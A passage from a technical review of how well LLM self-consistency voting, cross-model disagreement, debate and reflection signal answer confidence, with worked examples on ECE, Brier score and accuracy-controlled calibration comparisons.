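Some of the agreement also came from an option's position rather than its content. Ding sampled answers to 48 GPQA questions with the options in their original order and in two shuffled orders. GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content across the orders on 56% of questions, and the mini model's did on 35%. Shuffling lowered the mini model's accuracy from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, although the confidence intervals are wide. Both models chose option D much less often than chance, whatever it contained, so fifty samples with the options in one order can all share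 this bias.

The data have other weaknesses. Participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, nobody recorded the exact model versions, and some GPQA questions may have wrong answer keys. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with recorded versions and 20 samples each. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than the mini model's did (0.89 against 0.82), and both models were 48% accurate. Their ECEs were 0.41 and 0.34, but there were too few questions to establish a difference.

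Newer models show a milder version of the problem. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. It compared each answer with the answers to three variants of the question, which might be reworded, translated or have their options reordered. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8.

That percentage is weaker evidence of poor calibration than it seems, because even a perfectly calibrated system can make most of its errors with high confidence. Suppose such a system gives 95% confidence to 900 answers and 60% to another 100. It will make about 45 errors in the first group and 40 in the second. Overconfidence depends on the error rate among the confident answers. In the financial data, highly consistent answers were wrong 6% of the time and the others 34%. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, the confident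 answers were wrong 48% of the time.

### Reasoning and the collision index

Errors don't have to be unanimous to defeat a vote. They only have to agree with each other more than the correct answers do. Althoubi, in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures this with a collision index. If *n* samples on a question are wrong, and *n_a* of them give the wrong answer *a*, the index is

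$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

This is the probability that two wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer.

Suppose three of eight samples on the bicycle question are correct. If the five wrong answers are 40, 40, 45, 35 and 20, the index is (2 × 1)/(5 × 4) = 0.1, and the correct answer wins with three votes. If they are 40 four times and 45 once, the index is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 0.6, and 40 wins with four votes. The model is right equally often in both cases, but the vote gives the wrong answer in the second case more confidence (4/8) than it gives the correct answer in the first (3/8).

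Althoubi used Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which can answer with or without a long reasoning chain. Turning reasoning on or off does not change the weights, training or prompt, so none of these can explain a difference. Across five benchmarks, reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133.

Reasoning also made the models more accurate. Because the index needs at least two wrong samples per question, the two modes were compared on different sets of questions. To control for this, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only questions on which both modes gave at least two wrong samples. The table shows the index for these matched questions from AMC, a mathematics competition, and MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question. Only seven AMC questions qualified for the larger model, too few to include.

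| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.374 | 0.457 | 0.297 | 0.453 |
| AIME | 0.130 | 0.263 | 0.099 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.139 | 0.274 | – | – |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.642 | 0.771 | 0.649 | 0.746 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.620 | 0.744 | 0.678 | 0.766 |

The index rose in all nine comparisons, but each comparison used only 12 to 94 questions, and only three of the nine confidence intervals exclude zero. The direction of the change is therefore much better established than its size. Both models belong to the same family.

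Turning on reasoning reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were correct from 37% to 14% on average, but it made the remaining errors harder to detect from agreement between samples. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.869 without reasoning to 0.805 with it for the smaller model, and from 0.893 to 0.830 for the larger.

If wrong answers cluster, giving more weight to confident votes might overturn some wrong majorities. Althoubi tried six signals as weights, including token probabilities and response length, and a fitted combination of all six. Across eight models and five benchmarks, this gave 280 combinations, and none beat plain voting significantly after correction for multiple tests. Before correction, only five had a *p*-value below 0.05, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. Weighted and plain voting chose the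 same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

This tested how answers are chosen, so it doesn't rule out a better confidence score for the same answers. But the fitted combination gave little reason to expect one, because it ranked answers no better than the vote share did on benchmarks other than the one used to fit it.

### Dissenting votes that look just as certain

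Even when some samples disagree with the majority, the model's token probabilities may not show which answer is correct. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from Qwen2.5-7B for each GPQA-Diamond question. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of questions, although average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9%. On the questions where voting hurt, the correct answer was usually in the minority, if it appeared at all.

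Bahuguna tested whether the model was less certain in dissenting samples by comparing the probability of the option letter chosen in each sample with that of the next most likely letter. On 69 questions held back for this test, the median log-probability margin in dissenting samples was at least 20.4, which is odds of more than 700 million to one in favour of the chosen letter. The model was about as certain of its answers in these samples as in the majority samples.

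Across questions, the margin exceeded 10 in 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of incorrect ones, so it could help a little in spotting hard questions. But among samples for the same question, the difference was −1.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −5.0 to 2.2, so the margin could not help in choosing between the majority and a dissenter.

Bahuguna infers that the reasoning path has usually settled the answer before the model writes the letter. If so, the letter's probability shows only how firmly the path led to it. The evidence comes from one small model, because a planned test on a second failed when 29% of its responses ran out of tokens. The evidence also doesn't show that the reasoning itself is uninformative. Bahuguna cites work by Iwase and colleagues, who cut reasoning paths short and had models complete them again. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark,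 correct paths led back to their original answer more often than wrong paths did.

### What agreement on a wrong answer consists of

Samples can agree strongly on a wrong answer even when they are independent. If a model gives the same wrong answer 85% of the time, about 85% of fifty independent samples will give that answer.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, measured how far this simple explanation goes, using the data from Ding's audit. For each set of samples with a wrong majority, they estimated the model's accuracy and its preferences among the wrong answers from other sets for the same question. They then simulated independent votes with those preferences, kept the simulated votes in which a wrong answer won, and calculated

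$$\phi = \frac{\text{average winning vote share in the simulation}}{\text{average winning vote share in the data}}$$

where both averages cover wrong majorities only. A value of 1 means that independent votes with fixed preferences reproduce all of the agreement.

For the GPT-4.1 models, *φ* was 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME. Zhang, Tang and colleagues themselves sampled five open-weight models with a single prompt, and for these *φ* was 1.00 to 1.06 on both benchmarks. They attribute the excess over 1 to noise in the estimated preferences.

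The lower values for GPT-4.1 may have come from the course participants' different prompts. Letting preferences vary between sets of samples in the simulation more than made up the shortfall on AIME. But the two groups of models differed in both family and sampling procedure, so comparing them can't separate the effects of family from those of procedure.

Independent sampling worked as it should, at least for the open-weight models. The problem was in the preferences it measured, which more samples can't correct. The origin of these preferences is unknown. A preference could reflect a false belief from the training data, a calculation error that is easy to make, or the position of an option.

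### Dissent from other prompts

Split votes are still useful even when some errors are shared. In the financial data, the less consistent answers were wrong nearly six times as often as the highly consistent ones. Shared errors do limit how many mistakes minority answers can reveal, and that limit depends on how the samples are obtained.

Changing the prompt is one way to get more dissent. About 47% of the errors that Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recorded were identical across every variant of the question. In the rest, at least one variant produced a different answer. The same questions appear many times in these data, so the percentages are less certain than they would be with thousands of independent observations.

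Changing the prompt also changes some correct answers. Two-thirds of the less consistent answers in the financial data were right. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but stayed consistent across logical rewordings for only 60.3% of them. A vote over different wordings therefore needs its own recalibration, because a dissenting answer may mean only that one wording was harder.

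### Dissent from other models

A second model may not share the first one's misconception. Tan and colleagues found that on questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but the figure excludes cases where Llama gave the same wrong answer in most but not all of its samples.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turned such differences into a score. Let *s*_self be the average similarity in meaning among a model's own responses, and *s*_cross the average similarity between its responses and those of a panel of models. Their total uncertainty is

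$$(1 - s_{\text{self}}) + (s_{\text{self}} - s_{\text{cross}}) = 1 - s_{\text{cross}}$$

The first term measures how much the model disagrees with itself, and the second measures how much more it disagrees with the panel. If a model always gives one answer and the panel gives unrelated ones, the first term is 0 and the second is close to 1. The model's agreement with itself cancels out when the two terms are added.

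Disagreement from the panel was most useful where the vote was least informative. Among the 5% of answers on which a model agreed with itself most, the panel still disagreed more with wrong answers than with right ones. On all ten tasks, two responses from each of five models did better on average than ten from one model. AUROC rose by 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several documents, but much less on GSM8K. On SimpleQA, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

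Hamidieh and colleagues describe these gains as better calibration, but AUROC measures only discrimination, and they report no ECE. Like the vote share, the method works poorly when a question has many valid answers.

Models from different companies often make the same errors, which leaves fewer minority answers to consider. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after allowing for a common developer. In a small check of this kind in Ding's audit, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of those.

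Zhang, Gondara and Novikova calculated that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 would make about 45 shared errors in 4,264 comparisons if their mistakes were independent. They found 282, including 159 on which both models were highly consistent. But their calculation treats all questions as equally hard, and difficult questions would produce some shared errors even without a common misconception. The models may also have given different wrong answers, and comparing those answers would still reveal a problem.

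Shared errors reduce the value of a second model. In Ding's audit, a near-unanimous GPT-4.1 answer on GPQA had a 52% chance of being right. Suppose a hypothetical second model is right on 80% of the questions that GPT-4.1 gets right and on 30% of those it gets wrong.

| When both are wrong, they choose the same option | Chance GPT-4.1 is right if the models agree | Chance GPT-4.1 is right if they disagree |
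|---|---|---|
| 33% of the time (random choice) | 79% | 22% |
| 60% of the time | 67% | 27% |

Agreement is weaker evidence when the models share errors, but disagreement still lowers the chance that an answer is right by almost half. The second model's answer therefore helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones in a group where GPT-4.1's own votes barely differ.

Using that dissent to choose a better answer is harder. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) examined 31,900 small groups drawn from 30 models. In every group, another member was right on some questions that the best member got wrong, but majority votes in groups of three beat the best member only about 10% of the time. A weaker model's objection may justify lowering confidence in an answer even when it doesn't justify replacing the answer.

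## Whether reading dissenting reasoning informs the model or inflates its confidence

When samples disagree, the vote share already reflects how many dissent. Reading the dissenters' reasoning adds information only if it helps distinguish questions where they are right from questions with the same vote count where they are wrong. Trained readers can do this to some extent, at least when choosing an answer. But models that debate one another tend to become more confident whether they are right or wrong, and part of any change in confidence may come from how the prompt presents an answer rather than from what the dissenters wrote.

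### Reading solutions where they diverge

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built AgentAuditor, a system that compares solutions only where their reasoning diverges. Three agents, copies of a language model that exchange messages, first work on a question. The software splits each agent's solution into steps and merges steps with similar meanings, forming a tree that forks wherever the reasoning differs. At each fork, another model, the auditor, reads the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, then picks the branch with the sounder arithmetic, logic and assumptions.

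In one example, six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni, and the two kinds of pie have different numbers of slices. One agent added the ten slices together before converting them to pies, and another counted seven people instead of six. The auditor rejected both branches and kept the third, which gave the correct total of six pies.

Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on pairs of branches, one leading to the correct answer and one to a wrong answer. The correct branch sometimes had more votes and sometimes fewer, so the auditor could not do well by always following the majority or always opposing it. The table gives the percentage of questions each method answered correctly when the majority was right and when only a minority was.

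| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Judge reading whole solutions | 89.6 | 6.7 | 83.3 | 72.7 |
| Model solving the question again | 76.9 | 34.7 | 75.0 | 3.6 |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3 | 65.4 | 91.7 | 81.8 |

On GSM8K, AgentAuditor loses 2.7% of correct majorities and recovers 65.4% of correct minorities, so it beats voting if there is at least one correct minority for every 24 correct majorities. The judge that reads whole solutions would need about three correct minorities for every two correct majorities.

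The auditor's prompt includes the number of agents behind each branch as a hint. When only a minority is right, that hint favours the wrong answer, so the auditor can't be recovering correct answers by following the count. The figures for correct majorities are harder to interpret because they may include unanimous votes, where the auditor has no wrong answer to choose. The benefit shrinks as models improve. On GSM8K, the gain over voting was 3.3 to 4.1 points with Llama-3.2-3B but only 0.4 to 0.7 with Qwen2.5-7B.

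Yang and colleagues measure answer selection and report no confidence scores, so their results are not direct evidence about calibration. But their test on MuSiQue, whose questions combine several facts, shows how an auditor's choices might be used to set confidence. The three agents disagreed on about 60% of the questions, and on those the majority answer was right 24.6% of the time. We can calculate from the published rates how often the majority answer was right when the auditor kept it and when the auditor preferred a dissenting answer.

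| Reader | Preferred a dissenting answer | Majority right in those cases | Majority right when the reader kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reading whole solutions | 49.2% | 20% | 29% |
| AgentAuditor, untrained | 41.5% | 11% | 34% |
| AgentAuditor, trained | 50.3% | 11% | 38% |

A system could use the trained auditor's choice to split these questions into two groups, one with 11% confidence in the majority answer and one with 38%. Some of that difference may come from the votes. Three agents can split 2-1 or 1-1-1, and a reader has good reason to reject the "majority" answer more often when only one agent gave it. Comparing only the 2-1 splits would show how much the reasoning adds.

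The same figures show that audited answers are still often wrong. When the trained auditor replaced the majority answer, the new answer was right only 25.8% of the time, compared with 38% for the majority answers it kept. The system should therefore be less confident when the auditor overturns the majority than when it upholds it. Shuffling the branches also changed 11.9% of the auditor's decisions on MuSiQue, although overall accuracy stayed about the same.

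### Training a model to combine solutions

In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) gave a model eight complete solutions in one prompt and told it that any, all or none might be correct. The model then wrote its own solution. They trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever its final answer was correct.

Without this training, reading the solutions worked about as well as counting the answers. On the 2025 AIME problems, voting over eight samples from Qwen3-1.7B scored 45.9%, while the same model scored 44.9% when it read those samples. Training raised the model's score to 50.0%. Across four sets of competition problems, the trained model beat voting by 2.8 to 5.4 percentage points.

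When Zhao and colleagues trained the model only on groups of solutions with a wrong majority, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems was 64.2%, below the 67.9% from voting. Adding one group with a right majority for every two with a wrong one raised accuracy to 70.7%. The model apparently needs both kinds of examples to learn when to keep the majority answer and when to overturn it.

Zhao and colleagues group their results by how many of the eight solutions shared the most common answer, and don't give separate accuracies for questions with right and wrong majorities. The trained reader gained most when that number was small and roughly matched voting when it was large, so reading helped much less where a wrong answer had most of the votes.

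This experiment also measures answer selection, and not all of the gain can be attributed to dissent, because the reader may produce an answer that none of the eight solutions contains. In one published example, the answers it discussed included 15, 28 and 508, all wrong, and it worked out the correct answer, 510, itself. Solving the question again with the help of earlier attempts is useful, but it is different from recognising that a dissenter was right.

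### Confidence when the voters read each other

In a debate, voters read one another's reasoning and may change their answers, often over several rounds and while seeing which answer the majority favors. When a model reflects on sampled answers, it can read a fixed set of independently drawn samples, and the original votes don't change. Mirror-Consistency falls between the two because its checklists affect later samples. Evidence from debates is therefore only an indirect guide to reflection, but it includes measurements of confidence, which the two selection studies lack.

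*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of three, five or seven agents built on open models. In the first round, each agent answered alone and stated its confidence. In later rounds, it saw the other agents' answers, confidence and explanations before revising. A standard debate ended when the agents agreed or after five rounds.

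From the first round to the last, stated confidence rose by 10.49 points in debates that ended on a wrong answer and by 5.54 points in debates that ended on a correct one. The final averages were 89.3 and 93.1, respectively. Subtracting the rises gives first-round averages of about 79 and 88. The gap therefore shrank from nearly nine points to less than four, making the agents' confidence a worse guide to whether they were right.

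However, confidence started lower in the wrong debates, so it had more room to rise. In both groups, it covered roughly half of the remaining distance to 100, which looks more like a general drift towards certainty than an effect specific to errors. The rise cannot be attributed to reading other agents' reasoning, because Pitre and colleagues had no comparison group that answered repeatedly without communicating. The stopping rule may also contribute, since the last round was often the one in which the agents agreed.

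However, agents that changed their answer gained more confidence in debates that ended with the correct answer (10.56 points) than in debates that ended with a wrong one (7.42 points). This might mean that better arguments were more convincing, or only that the agents had joined a larger majority.

When only a minority of agents started with the correct answer, the debate usually ended on a wrong one. In 5.78% of debates, the initial majority was wrong but a minority was right, and the final answer was correct. In another 13.50%, a minority was right in the first round but the final answer was wrong. With seven agents, the figures were 2.50% and 17.70%. Teams recovered from a wrong initial majority in 20.73% of debates, so most recoveries began without a correct dissenter.

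Bertalanič and Fortuna did include comparison groups without useful communication: copies given unrelated reasoning and copies given only their own previous answer. The next table uses each copy's stated confidence rather than the vote share. The "gap" is the average confidence in right answers minus the average confidence in wrong ones, and overconfidence is measured against the accuracy of individual copies. Both are in percentage points.

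| Benchmark and model | Gap, peers' reasoning | Gap, unrelated reasoning | Gap, own answer | Overconfidence, peers' reasoning | Overconfidence, unrelated reasoning | Overconfidence, own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.4 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 41.8 | 43.2 | 43.7 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 1.9 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 83.7 | 73.5 | 60.6 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 7.4 | 7.4 | 9.3 | 52.4 | 64.1 | 56.0 |
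| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 1.4 | 0.7 | 4.2 | 35.2 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 39.9 | 37.6 | 34.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 40.9 | 45.7 | 43.4 |

Compared with revising alone, reading peers' reasoning narrowed the gap between stated confidence in right and wrong answers in all six cases, so confidence became less useful for telling the two apart. Unrelated reasoning also narrowed the gap in all six, so the content of the peers' arguments was not needed for this effect.

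Overconfidence rose in only three of the six cases, and the debaters' stated confidence contributed little to the increase. That confidence never differed by more than 1.6 points from that of copies revising alone. For Ministral-3-8B on GSM-Hard, confidence was 98.1 with peers and 97.9 without, while accuracy was 14.4% with peers and 37.3% without. Stated confidence had little room to rise, since 78% to 96% of the scores, depending on the model, were already at the maximum of 100 before any discussion. In these experiments, debate inflated the vote share much more than it inflated stated confidence.

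Many of the failed debates started with a correct dissenting answer. In 96 of the 100 cases where Ministral-3-8B solved a GSM-Hard problem by revising alone but not by debating, at least one copy had the right answer before the debate began. Increasing model size alone may not fix this. In a preliminary test on GSM-Hard, copies of Qwen2.5-32B adopted the most common peer answer 95.4% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

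### Reflection without debate

In *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024) tested reflection by drawing four independent answers from GPT-3.5, having it criticise each one separately, and then showing it all the answers and criticisms before asking for a final answer. In a comparison condition, the model saw the same kind of list without the criticisms, which separates the effect of reflecting from the effect of seeing several answers.

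Reflection helped on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, but lowered accuracy on HotpotQA from 80.8% to 76.2%. LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy on HotpotQA fell similarly, from 62.9% to 57.5%.

To find out when reflection does harm, Li and colleagues increased the number of candidate answers to ten and altered the background text to produce more wrong ones. Reflection helped only when few candidates were correct, and it became harmful when about 20% were correct on easy questions, 30% on medium ones and 50% on hard ones. A developer can't apply these thresholds directly without knowing which candidates are correct. Li and colleagues suggest using the consistency of the answers instead, which again means counting votes.

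They also measured how often the final answer matched the majority of the candidates. Without criticisms, the model strongly tended to follow the majority. With them, it did so less often, whatever proportion of the candidates was correct. Accuracy suffered when most candidates were right, so the model seems to have become more willing to depart from any majority, not mainly from wrong ones. If a confidence score fell for the same reason, it would fall for right and wrong answers alike, as people's confidence seems to have done when they wrote contrary reasons.

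Li and colleagues also measured confidence directly. They asked a model to rate its understanding from −5 to 5 on twenty questions for which all ten candidates were correct and twenty for which all ten were wrong. It usually gave a 4 or 5 in both groups.

### The same answer from a different speaker

A general discount can also come from a prompt's layout. Chat models receive a conversation divided into user turns and model turns. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, placed the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's, and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. They did this for every option of each MMLU question, so the answer attributed to the model was often one it would not have chosen.

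Across six open models, average confidence was higher when the answer was presented as the model's own. The difference was 15.8 points when confidence was measured by the probability of "true", 18.1 when the model was asked for a percentage and 26.8 when it was asked for a phrase such as "very high". ECE was also higher, by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261 respectively. For GPT-5.2, confidence rose by 7.6 to 22.2 points depending on the method. The effect varied between models. On GSM8K, it averaged 10.1 to 19.5 points across the six open models, but for Qwen3-30B it was between 0.7 and 8.5.

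The discount did not clearly depend on whether the answer was right, and it did not remove all the overconfidence. The model's confidence in a question's four options, which can't all be correct, added up on average to between 198% and 315% when they appeared as its own answers, and to between 135% and 243% when they came from the user.

This finding is compatible with evidence that debating models readily adopt their peers' answers, because here the model judged one answer at a time, without seeing a rival answer or a majority. A model can assign higher confidence to an answer because it appears to be its own and still switch when several other models disagree.

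For reflection, lower confidence is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned from dissent. Suppose a system asks a model for its confidence in its own answer, then shows it that answer as "Solution 1" beside a dissenting "Solution 2" and asks again. The answer is no longer in the model's own turn, and that change alone might lower confidence by ten or twenty points, even if Solution 2 were nonsense. If the model was overconfident, its ECE would improve. A fair comparison would put the answer in the same place, with the same wording, both times.

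### What would show that content matters

If a model uses the content of dissent, its confidence in the majority answer should fall more when the dissent is right than when it is wrong. The comparison should use questions with the same vote split and the same initial confidence, because correct dissent is likely to be more common on close votes and a higher initial score has further to fall. A drop caused only by the framing of the dissent would be about equal in both cases, so it would cancel out.

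In an invented example, 100 questions each have a 7-3 vote and an initial confidence of 0.80. The majority is right on 65, the dissenters are right on 25, and both are wrong on 10. The table compares two ways reading the dissent might lower average confidence to 0.65.

| Change in confidence | Confidence when dissent is right | Confidence when dissent is wrong | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
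| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| Same fall on every question | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 |
| Larger fall when dissent is right | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.151 | 0.86 |

The uniform fall in confidence has a perfect ECE, although the model has learned nothing about which majorities are wrong. The informed response has a worse ECE than making no change, because confidence still falls too little when the dissent is right and too much when it is wrong. However, its Brier score and AUROC are much better, and recalibration could correct the confidence scale. Researchers who compared the methods by ECE alone would therefore choose the wrong one.

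Even if confidence fell more after correct dissent than after incorrect dissent, the dissenting reasoning might not be the cause. A model that solves the question again may notice on its own that the majority is wrong. It will do this most often on questions within its ability, where correct dissent is also more likely. Researchers could test this by replacing the dissent with irrelevant or shuffled text and measuring how much confidence still falls.

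## How higher accuracy can pass for better calibration

A system that gets more answers right can lower its ECE without improving its confidence scores. Suppose it gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, for an ECE of 0.20. If a better prompt raises its accuracy to 80% and the scores stay at 90%, the ECE falls to 0.10. This can happen with Mirror-Consistency, because reflection sometimes changes which answer wins the vote, but not with DINCO and other methods that score a fixed answer.

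This helps users who take the scores literally, since 90% is now closer to the model's actual accuracy. But it isn't evidence that weighing minority answers made the scores more sensible, because any other method that raised accuracy by ten points would have had the same effect.

### The same confidence at a higher accuracy

Let *a* be the accuracy and *q* the confidence that the system gives to every answer. All the answers fall in one bin, so

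$$\text{ECE} = |a - q|$$

In the Brier score, each right answer contributes (1 − *q*)² and each wrong one *q*², which gives

$$\text{Brier} = a(1-q)^2 + (1-a)q^2 = q^2 + a(1-2q)$$

When *q* is above 0.5, the factor 1 − 2*q* is negative, so every additional right answer lowers the Brier score. With *q* at 0.9, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% lowers the score from 0.25 to 0.17.

Higher accuracy lowers ECE only if the system was overconfident. An underconfident system can look worse calibrated because it has become more accurate. With *q* at 0.6, the same gain in accuracy raises ECE from 0.10 to 0.20, although the Brier score improves from 0.22 to 0.20.

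Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, derive both formulas and extend the argument to confidence that varies between answers. Suppose that confidence averages *μ*₁ on right answers and *μ*₀ on wrong ones, and that a change in accuracy leaves both averages alone. If confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, then

$$\text{ECE} = \underbrace{\mu_0 + a\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0)}_{\text{mean confidence}} - \;a \;=\; \mu_0 - a\,\bigl[1 - (\mu_1 - \mu_0)\bigr]$$

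If confidence averages 0.95 on right answers and 0.80 on wrong ones, each percentage point of accuracy gained lowers ECE by 0.0085. The reduction is slightly less than 0.01 because replacing a wrong answer with a right one also raises average confidence.

In 40 comparisons between a stronger and a weaker model, the difference in accuracy correlated at −0.67 with the difference in ECE. The formula predicts a negative correlation, but stronger models may also have better confidence scores, so we can't tell from the correlation how much of the relationship is due to the formula alone.

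### Where Mirror-Consistency's gains came from

ECE adds up the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy. When every bin is overconfident, all the gaps have the same sign, and the weighted sum reduces to

$$\text{ECE} = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

A fall in ECE then equals the rise in accuracy plus the fall in mean confidence. Qwen-turbo's vote shares were overconfident, so this should hold at least roughly for that model. Huang and colleagues do not split their gains this way, but we can do so using their published accuracies and ECEs.

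| Qwen-turbo | Fall in ECE | From higher accuracy | From lower confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.052 | 0.018 | 0.034 |
| SVAMP | 0.093 | 0.039 | 0.054 |

Higher accuracy accounts for 35% of the gain on GSM8K and 42% on SVAMP. These shares are probably upper limits, because additional right answers usually bring higher confidence, so accuracy alone would have lowered ECE by slightly less. Drawing ten samples instead of twenty also puts Mirror-Consistency at a disadvantage here, because it slightly inflates the winning vote share.

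Most of the improvement therefore came from lower vote shares, as we would expect if reflection exposed real doubt. But vote shares may have dropped equally for right and wrong answers, and we can't check this without AUROC values or Brier scores.

The assumption behind the split is not exactly true on SVAMP. Under that assumption, self-consistency's accuracy of 79.1% and its ECEs imply an average vote share of 0.987 and an average first-second distance of 0.964. But if the majority answer gets 98.7% of the votes on average, the runner-up can average at most 1.3%, so the distance would have to be at least 0.974. Some bins must therefore have been underconfident. The discrepancy is about 0.01, small compared with a fall of 0.093.

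The same split would be wrong for GPT-3.5-turbo on GSM8K, and the simplest explanation is that this model's vote shares were too low. First-second distance can never exceed the vote share, so if vote shares were too high, the distance should usually have been closer to the accuracy and had a lower ECE. It had a higher one, 0.170 compared with 0.081 for the vote share. The entropy score, which is usually lower still, had an ECE of 0.291 on the ordinary samples. The distance also cannot have been overconfident in every bin, because with an accuracy of 85.4% its average would have been 0.854 + 0.170 = 1.024, above its maximum of 1.

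When every bin is underconfident, ECE equals accuracy minus mean confidence, so higher accuracy alone makes it worse. ECE then falls only if vote shares rise by more than accuracy does. The checklists may have pulled later samples towards the leading answer, and halving the number of samples would also have slightly inflated that answer's share. If so, Mirror-Consistency improved calibration by increasing agreement among GPT-3.5-turbo's samples, and partly by reducing it among Qwen-turbo's. Huang and colleagues discuss calibration curves only for Qwen-turbo, so the explanation for GPT-3.5-turbo rests on the ECE figures.

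### Comparing calibration at equal accuracy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues argue that a fair comparison should first equalise the two models' accuracy. Their framework, ACE (accuracy-controlled evaluation), offers three ways to do this.

Instance-aligned calibration keeps only the questions that both models answered correctly or both answered wrongly. The two models therefore have the same accuracy on these questions, and the analyst computes ECE or the Brier score as usual.

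Distribution-aligned calibration keeps every question and changes how much each one counts. If model A has accuracy *a*_A and model B has the lower accuracy *a*_B, each of A's answers gets the weight

$$w = \begin{cases} a_B / a_A & \text{if the answer is right} \\ (1 - a_B)/(1 - a_A) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

so that A's weighted accuracy equals *a*_B.

Candidate-aligned calibration pools both models' answers to a question and has each model give its confidence in every pooled answer. The analyst then compares the two models' scores on the same answers.

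The comparisons covered eight pairs of model configurations, either a large and a small model or the same model with more and less reasoning. Each pair answered five sets of questions, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured confidence by asking for a percentage, by the probability of "True", and by the share of ten runs that matched the first run's answer. On TriviaQA, for example, Qwen2.5-72B was right 71.7% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 41.4%. When confidence was measured by stated percentages, the larger model had the lower ECE, 0.206 against 0.328. Reweighting the larger model's answers to match the smaller model's accuracy raised its ECE to 0.400. On the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, their ECEs were nearly equal, 0.276 for the larger and 0.270 for the smaller.

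The model with the better raw score ranked worse after the adjustment in 265 of 720 comparisons, though many of these reversals were uncertain. At least one of the three adjustments reversed the ECE ranking in 86 of 120 combinations of model pair, benchmark and confidence method, but only 31 of the 120 had raw and adjusted differences in opposite directions with both 95% confidence intervals excluding zero.

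Reversals were also much less common when the accuracies differed by less than ten percentage points, as they do for self-consistency and Mirror-Consistency. With Qwen-turbo on SVAMP, reflection raised accuracy from 79.1% to 83.0%. Mirror-Consistency's weighted accuracy returns to 79.1% if each right answer has a weight of 0.791/0.830 = 0.953 and each wrong answer a weight of 0.209/0.170 = 1.229. Out of 1,000 answers, the 830 right ones then count as 791 and the 170 wrong ones as 209.

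The exact result depends on how Mirror-Consistency's confidence differed between right and wrong answers, which Huang and colleagues do not report, but we can calculate its range. If every bin was overconfident, the average vote share was about 0.933 and the ECE 0.103. Reweighting lowers the accuracy by 0.039 and the average confidence by 0.039 × (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀), so

$$\text{ECE after reweighting} = 0.142 - 0.039\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

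The difference *μ*₁ − *μ*₀ can be at most 0.39, because average confidence in right answers can't exceed 1. If average confidence was at least as high for right answers as for wrong ones, the ECE after reweighting is between 0.127 and 0.142. That is still lower than self-consistency's 0.196, so Mirror-Consistency keeps an advantage in this case, though a smaller one.

### How matching on outcomes can mislead

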